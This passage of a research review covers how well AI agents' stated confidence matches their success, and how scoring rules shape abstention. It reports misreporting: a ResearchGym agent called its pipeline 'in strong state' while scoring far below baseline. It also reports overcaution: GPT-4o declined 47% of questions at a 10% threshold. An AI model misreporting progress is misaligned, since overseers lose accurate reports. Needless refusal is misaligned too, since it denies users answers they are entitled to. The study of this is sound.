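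Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate made it less overconfident. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at roughly twice the cost per task. In one case, the reviewer in an ordinary review gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that added a missing data field. When told to look for bugs, it correctly found that another function would still leave the field out of the results, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

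For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instruction lowered estimates by almost the same amount for good patches (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points). A simple statistical correction of the original estimates calibrated them far better, with an ECE of 0.01. For Claude, estimates fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. This suggests the review found real faults, but again the sample is too small to be sure.

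Asking another company's model for a second opinion did not help much either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction about the agent's success on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than those from another model family, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident whichever patches they rated, so favouritism toward their own work can't be the main cause of this.

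These agents solved about a third of the tasks at most, so stronger ones could look better calibrated just by succeeding more often.

The confidence an agent expresses during a long research task can be even further from its results. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent trying to improve a reinforcement learning method. Late in the task it wrote, "Pipeline is in strong state", when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. It made such statements after changing code or starting a job, without first comparing its results with the baseline. When intermediate results were poor, agents tended to attribute them to the settings or the length of training and keep tuning an approach that didn't work.

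### Features of the whole trajectory

Instead of asking the agent, a researcher can look for signs of trouble in the token probabilities of the whole run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compute 48 numbers from each trajectory, in four groups:

- how confidence changes from one step to the next;
- how much it varies among the tokens within a step;
- its level and spread in the first and last steps;
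- the number of steps and their length.

A logistic model then combines these features *x* into one probability:

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* from runs already marked as successes or failures. Zhang and colleagues used at most 500 runs per benchmark. They chose this simple model because larger neural networks gave unstable results with so little data. Their better version drops features that contribute little.

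| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, trajectory features | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, trajectory features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the method removed about 95% of the expected calibration error (ECE) but hardly improved discrimination between successful and failed runs. When a failed run was paired with a successful one, the failed run still had the higher confidence about 36% of the time. Most of the reduction in ECE came from lowering the average confidence. The agent had stated high confidence while failing most of the questions, and the model learned from the marked runs that success was rare.

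The method's Brier score on this exam was 0.09, no better than a constant forecast of 10% would get for an agent that succeeds in one run out of ten. Such a forecast requires no knowledge of individual runs. A supervisor could use the method to learn that the agent is unreliable on such questions, but would get little help in finding the few correct answers.

Temperature scaling, applied to the token probabilities of the last step, left ECE at 0.436 on the same exam, probably because dividing a logit by a positive number moves a probability toward 50% but never past it. The constant *b* can lower the average forecast to any level, including below 50%.

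The discrimination gains on SimpleQA and GPQA are larger, so the features do carry some information about individual runs. Part of that information is length. When Zhang and colleagues combined the runs from seven benchmarks, the five features describing the number and length of steps had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. Both figures overstate how well the features predict the success of individual runs, because a method can score well on a mixed collection by recognising which runs come from an easy benchmark. The best AUROC on any single benchmark was 0.816.

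Like the corrections in the previous section, the fitted model can lose its calibration on a new benchmark and still rank runs equally well. A version trained on MMLU-Pro, where the agent did much better, had an AUROC of 0.645 on Humanity's Last Exam, as good as the version trained on that exam. But its ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for the version trained on the exam. The model transferred well between similar tasks. A version trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than one trained on HotpotQA.

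Training on a wider mix of tasks improved calibration. Zhang and colleagues fitted one model to the seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require planning and several tools. Its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a model trained on GAIA's own 165 tasks and 0.382 for the raw token probabilities of the last step. The GAIA-trained model had better discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.686 against 0.647. The method needs token probabilities from every step, so it can't be used with providers that hide them.

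### Training an agent on the final outcome

RLCR, described earlier, rewards a model for stating calibrated confidence in a single answer. In October 2026, Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applied the same idea to the steps of an agent. After every action, the agent states the chance *c* that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, every one of its steps earns a calibration reward of

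$$1-(c-Y)^2$$

where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent makes six attempts at each task, and GRPO compares them. This target avoids the question of whether a single step was correct, which is hard to answer when a task can be done in many ways.

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld with four versions of this reward, each with an added term that discourages extreme or uniform confidence. ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the share of tasks completed stayed at about 20%. A control that rewarded only the correct output format didn't improve calibration.

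Much of the gain again came from learning the average success rate. The agent's confidence averaged 47.5% before training and between 8% and 16% afterwards, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. Although 20% of attempts succeeded, failed attempts lasted longer and so contributed more steps. Always stating 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so some were hardly better than that constant forecast.

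The first three steps are a fairer test because run length does not yet help predict success. On these steps, AUROC rose after training from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. An operator who can continue only a few runs would therefore choose somewhat better after training.

The improvement might come from recognising hard tasks or from recognising bad attempts. Suppose an agent tries an easy task and a hard task six times each, and succeeds five times on the easy one and once on the hard one. If it always states 83% confidence on the easy task and 17% on the hard one, it is calibrated and its overall AUROC is 0.83. But within either task every attempt gets the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5 and you can't tell from the forecast which attempt is going wrong.

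In ALFWorld, the trained agent had mostly learned to recognise hard tasks. Before training, the agent stated a 50% chance of success at the first step on all 64 tasks in one test. After training, first-step AUROC was between 0.642 and 0.700. However, AUROC for separating successful from failed attempts at the same task showed no detectable improvement over the first three steps. It was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards. This comparison is imprecise because it rests on at most 13 tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared when measured over full attempts.

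An agent that recognises hard tasks can pass them to a person before it starts, but a supervisor deciding when to interrupt an attempt that has gone wrong needs a signal that depends on how the attempt is going.

### An outside predictor meets a new agent

A separate program can also watch the agent and forecast the outcome. Companies that test agents could save money this way by stopping a run as soon as its result is clear. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (September 2026), Cao examined whether such a predictor stays calibrated on an agent it wasn't trained on.

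The predictor applies decision trees to the text of the agent's actions and the feedback it receives. One part estimates the chance of success and another the chance of failure, and the run stops when either reaches 95%. Cao used 4,989 recorded runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified. To test the predictor on new agents, Cao held out each model in turn and trained a predictor on the other nine.

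The predictor stopped 2,822 runs early. When it forecast success, its average confidence was 96.6% and it was right 94.6% of the time. It forecast failure less often and less reliably, with average confidence of 96.1% and accuracy of 85.4%. The predictor was more overconfident on GPT-5 mini's runs. It stopped 235 of them as near-certain successes, but only 78% of those had succeeded.

To check that this wasn't caused by differences between the trained predictors, Cao left out two models at a time and applied one predictor to both, for all 45 pairs. The median difference in calibration between the two models was 1.8 percentage points for forecasts of success and 3.9 for forecasts of failure, below the 5 points set in advance as a sign of a general problem. Two errors persisted whichever other model was left out. Forecasts of success for GPT-5 mini were about 14 points too confident, and forecasts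 of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 11 points too confident. These figures are already corrected for each model's true success rate, so differences in ability between these agents and those in the training data explain only part of the errors.

The correction also uses the agent's success rate, which an operator wouldn't know for a new agent until someone had marked its runs. Without the correction, the predictor tended to make larger errors in forecasting success for models that solved fewer tasks (correlation −0.79 across the ten models).

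Cao looked for the same two errors on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The predictor never became confident enough to forecast success for GPT-5 mini, so Cao couldn't test for that agent's error, and the error for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't meet the criteria for persistence. The errors may therefore be specific to particular combinations of agent and benchmark. Before relying on the 95% threshold for a new agent, an operator has to let the agent finish some runs on the intended kind of task and mark the results, which uses up part of the savings from stopping early.

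## Do models and people act well on reported confidence?

Confidence changes an outcome only when a model or a person acts on it. A model can answer "I don't know" when its confidence is low, and a person can use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. Either can act badly even when the confidence is accurate.

### Why a calibrated base model gives false answers

Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 that a calibrated base model can't avoid false statements altogether. Their proof compares writing text with an easier task, sorting plausible texts into *V* valid ones and *E* false ones. Any language model can do the sorting if a researcher counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. Suppose that half the test texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random false ones, and that this method sorts a share *s* of them wrongly.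 The chance that the model writes a false text is then at least

$$2s-\frac{V}{E}-\delta$$

where δ is the gap between how often the model writes texts above the cut-off and how often they occur in the training distribution. Pretraining should keep δ small, because a large gap would be another missed chance to lower the loss.

Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the method rejects every date, including the right one. It is wrong on the valid half of the test, so *s* is one half, and δ is zero because no text has a probability above the cut-off. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often the model writes a wrong date.

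A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no mistakes here. But if the training distribution always gives a date, the model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs there, so δ equals 1 and the formula no longer requires any errors. The calibration in the proof therefore concerns how often a model writes each text. A model that declines to answer can lose that kind of calibration and still state its confidence accurately, such as 0.3% for a guess at the date.

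For facts that follow no pattern, the proof gives the minimum error rate described earlier, which is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The full version subtracts correction terms, which matter when there are few examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear once among 100 million training examples, the minimum for a calibrated model is about 18%. With 10,000 examples, the corrections exceed 90 percentage points, so the result gives no useful minimum.

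### Why usual grading rewards a guess

Later training could teach a model to decline such questions, but most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer (see the section on preference tuning). A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, illustrates this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and got 76.8% wrong. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many mistakes. Deducting even a tenth of a point for each mistake would reverse the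 ranking. When both models were told to answer every question, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%.

Plain RLVR uses the same marking scheme, since its checker rewards only correct answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports how many factual questions models left unanswered before and after training for reasoning. The last two columns cover only questions that all the compared models of the same size attempted.

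| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| The same size, after supervised training on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| The same size, after reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| The same size, after supervised training on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
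| The same size, after reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, after reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Reasoning models attempted far more questions in all three families. In the two Qwen families, nearly all of the increase was already present in versions trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the Qwen results don't support attributing it directly to reinforcement learning. Those versions may have picked up the habit from R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The Qwen families also became no more accurate on the questions that all versions attempted, so their extra attempts don't reflect better knowledge. R1 was more accurate and better calibrated than V3, though Tu and colleagues describe its accuracy on the newly attempted questions as modest.

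### A penalty that sets the threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. They choose a threshold *t* and mark answers like the exam in the section on reinforcement learning, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. An answer with a chance *p* of being right then has an expected score of

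$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The average score for answering is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one with a 70% chance averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2 points, which would put the threshold at 67%.) Most benchmarks now have no penalty for wrong answers, which is equivalent to setting *t* to zero.

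Giving 1 point for a right answer, *t* points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, because it only shifts and rescales the scores. The 2026 experiments use this version because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams use. The new part of the proposal is to tell the model the rule. Otherwise, a cautious model does best under a large penalty and a bold one under a small penalty, so the ranking depends on a penalty the models weren't told. A model that is told the rule can do best at every penalty by answering when its chance of being right is above the threshold the penalty sets, and abstaining otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". An evaluator can test it without asking the model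 for its confidence, by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds.

### Frontier models under a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on four frontier models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With safeguard | Score, 1-point penalty stated | With safeguard |
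|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced mistakes in every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer focused on accuracy would leave it out. When scoring included the penalty, the safeguard raised every score, even if the models didn't know about the penalty. The penalty alone is therefore enough to make the safeguard worthwhile. Telling the models about the penalty also helped, because they adjusted to it. Without the safeguard, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the 1-point penalty was hidden and 0.18 when it was stated.

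All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, the score for declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or had reasonable estimates and failed to apply the rule.

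### Small models respond to the wording

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, designed an experiment to separate them. It covers 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of their training after pretraining. At a threshold of 75%, the share of questions that the models declined depended heavily on the wording:

| Text added to the question | Average abstention |
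|---|---|
| The rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| The rule, in the 2026 *Nature* wording | 20% |
| The rule, as a 3-point penalty | 24% |
| The rule, in two other wordings | 10% and 35% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

The threshold itself had almost no effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the "I abstain" line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should never make a model answer more. Some of the models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, in the worst case on 40% of questions. No fixed estimate of the chance of being right could justify this.

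The flat abstention with the "I abstain" line could still follow the rule if the models thought nearly all their answers were less than 50% likely to be right. A correction based on P(True) suggests that they had no good reason to think so. Moon used marked answers to convert P(True) into a probability. This put 46% of the answers above 50%, and 71% of those were right.

Another test showed each model its own candidate answer, the probability that the answer was right and the scoring rule, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means that the model switches between answering and abstaining exactly as the rule requires and 0 means that it ignores the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Their failure therefore can't come only from poor knowledge of their own accuracy. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But raising the threshold from 50%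 to 90% barely changed how often these two models abstained on real questions, so a model can apply the rule to a probability it is given and still not apply it when it answers real questions.

These results show that a single line of formatting can cause a high abstention rate, but they don't apply directly to frontier models, which did abstain more at higher thresholds. Large models can also be too cautious. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

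### Extreme payoffs

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested larger changes in the stakes. Their prompts announce a payoff of α for a right answer, −β for a wrong one and γ for abstaining. Answering then pays when the chance of being right is above

$$\frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Whenever the model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess, so they could tell whether it would have been right. The table shows GPT-5 mini's behaviour on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. The thresholds in the second column follow from the formula.

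| Payoffs for right, wrong, abstaining | Answering pays above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1, −1, +40 | Never | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 changed GPT-5 mini's behavior almost not at all. At the 100-point penalty, about 43% of the answers it still gave were wrong, so it lost an average of about 42 points per answer. The reward for abstaining had a much larger effect. But when that reward was 40 points, a model that followed the payoffs would never have answered, and GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the right answers it had. It responded to the general message that abstaining was welcome rather than to the actual payoffs.

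Prompts of this kind can still be useful. The full I-CALM method also includes a request for stated confidence and general principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Zong and colleagues compared it with ranking answers by stated confidence and withholding the same number from the bottom of the ranking. They scored each method by the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. I-CALM scored higher on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.380 against 0.328) and Llama 3 8B (0.490 against 0.275), but lower on GPT-5 mini (0.444 against 0.482).

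### Training a model to abstain

If instructions aren't enough, training might teach a model to follow the threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two ways of doing this with Qwen3-14B. In one, reinforcement learning taught the model itself when to answer or abstain. In the other, the model always answered, and a separately trained selector estimated how likely the answer was to be right and released it only if that estimate was above the threshold.

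Their study gave 1 − *t* points for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the earlier rule multiplied by 1 − *t*. The next table averages results over thresholds of 65% and 85%, which were not used in the reinforcement learning.

| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Of those, wrong | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
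| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Filter using the original model's P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released one and a half times as many answers as the P(True) filter, with a lower error rate. It did better because it separated correct answers from wrong ones more reliably, raising AUROC from 0.779 to 0.852. The filter did not improve when it was given the same training labels but could not learn new features.

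The four versions of reinforcement learning, each trained three times, gave inconsistent results. Part of the difficulty is that the method compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question and four are right. With the threshold *t* at 0.65, a right answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65, so each right answer's reward is 0.57 above the average of the other seven. With *t* at 0.85, the rewards are 0.15 and −0.85, and the difference is still 0.57. The threshold therefore has no effect on the update unless at least one of the eight responses is an abstention.

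Neither approach solved the problem of unfamiliar questions. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, every method scored below zero, the score a model would earn by always abstaining. The scores were low partly because the automatic grader required an exact match and rejected some valid answers. Correcting a sample of its grades raised the selector's score to −0.004, still slightly below zero.

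Moon found similar limits with OLMo 3 7B. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30%, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%. Adding a request for a short reply raised the share it answered at a threshold of 75% from 1% to more than 93%. With an external threshold on a corrected P(True), raising the threshold can't increase the number of answers released. But when Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 75%, the 12 versions scored worse on average than they would have by always abstaining.

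In these studies, systems were more dependable when the model estimated its chance of being right and a separate rule decided whether to show the answer. The rule's decisions are only as good as that estimate, so the model still needs to be well calibrated.

### What a human monitor does with confidence

A person supervising a model faces the same kind of threshold. Suppose a check costs *c* and catches every mistake, and a missed mistake costs *m*. The person should then accept an answer without checking when its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*/*m*. The threshold is about 92% for the supervisor in the first section, whose check cost 1 unit and whose missed mistake cost 12. Someone drafting an informal email might accept a threshold of 50%.

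Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that users adjust their trust to how confident a model appears. They also cite studies in which people were likely to act on a wrong answer that sounded confident and to double-check a right answer that sounded hesitant. In law, for example, leading models have invented court decisions and presented them with complete confidence, and a reader without legal training has no easy way to notice.

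More trust in confident answers is reasonable only if those answers are more often right. Suppose that a supervisor checks 20% of the answers that sound confident and 80% of those that sound hesitant, and that 30 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. The outcome depends on how the model distributes its hedges:

| How the model words its answers | Checks made | Mistakes caught, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
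| All confident | 20 | 6 |
| 40 hesitant, chosen at random | 44 | 13 |
| 40 hesitant, including 24 of the wrong ones | 44 | 20 |
| All hesitant | 80 | 24 |

The supervisor behaves the same way in all four rows. It catches the most mistakes when the model hedges everything, but only by checking almost everything. For the same effort, it catches about 50% more mistakes when hedges are well placed than when they are random. Instructions that only make a model sound more cautious would move it toward the last row without helping the supervisor decide what to check.

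A person must also interpret the wording correctly. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4's confidence phrases didn't match the accuracy people associate with them, so a user who knows what "likely" usually means could still misjudge how much to rely on the model.

Kalai and colleagues argue that in many applications a model should withhold a doubtful answer rather than show it with low confidence, because some users disregard the warning. They point out that a model that always gave false answers with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. Their argument is strongest for consumer products, where nobody may be checking the answers.

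A monitor loses useful information when a model withholds an uncertain answer. An answer with an 80% chance of being right may be good enough for someone drafting an email but not for a supervisor who needs 92%. If the model reports the 80%, each of them can decide whether to use the answer. If it only answers or abstains, it makes that decision for them without information about which threshold applies. Users could solve this by stating their threshold in the prompt, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely do.

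### What developers publish and expose

Monitors could correct for a model's miscalibration if developers published calibration figures, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the nine recent reports and model cards they reviewed. They describe the GPT-4 report as an exception whose example later releases did not follow.

Some developers publish measures that penalise guessing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. A model maximises this score by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The net score is a better measure than accuracy, but it gives little information about calibration. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions has a net score of 40, and so does one with 40 right answers and 60 abstentions. The second model is far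 safer for a user who needs 90% reliability, and the score doesn't show whether either model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer, but doesn't specify how much worse each is.

Users can measure calibration themselves, but they can't always use the best confidence signal. Zong and colleagues could compare their method with token probabilities only on the open Llama model, because the interfaces for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not provide them. A monitor for such models has to use stated confidence or repeated samples, which cost extra.

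### The case for reporting calibration as standard

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that the main obstacle is convention, since most benchmarks already supply what calibration measures need. Their 2026 position paper proposes that every benchmark result include a calibration score, that leaderboards add a column for it, and that reviewers treat a missing score as a flaw comparable to omitting basic training settings. The convention is strong even in machine translation, where researchers have long had systems that estimate translation quality without a reference but rarely report how well those estimates match a model's actual performance.

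They add that poor calibration can damage research. Many studies use one language model to grade another, to generate training data or to choose which examples people should label. If the confidence behind those choices is wrong, the errors pass into rankings and the next model's training data.

An extra column showing only ECE can mislead, as the first section explained, so it would need the Brier score, AUROC and accuracy beside it. Developers might also ignore the column. Kalai and colleagues note that existing hallucination tests have had limited adoption, so they want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, which developers already compete on. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the two proposals compatible.

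New scoring rules would need safeguards, since a line of formatting can raise a model's abstention rate without making it follow the scoring rule. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change consistently with the stated threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer. Evaluators should also check how the grader recognises abstentions. For one small reasoning model Moon tested, one method counted 20% of replies as abstentions and another counted 1%.
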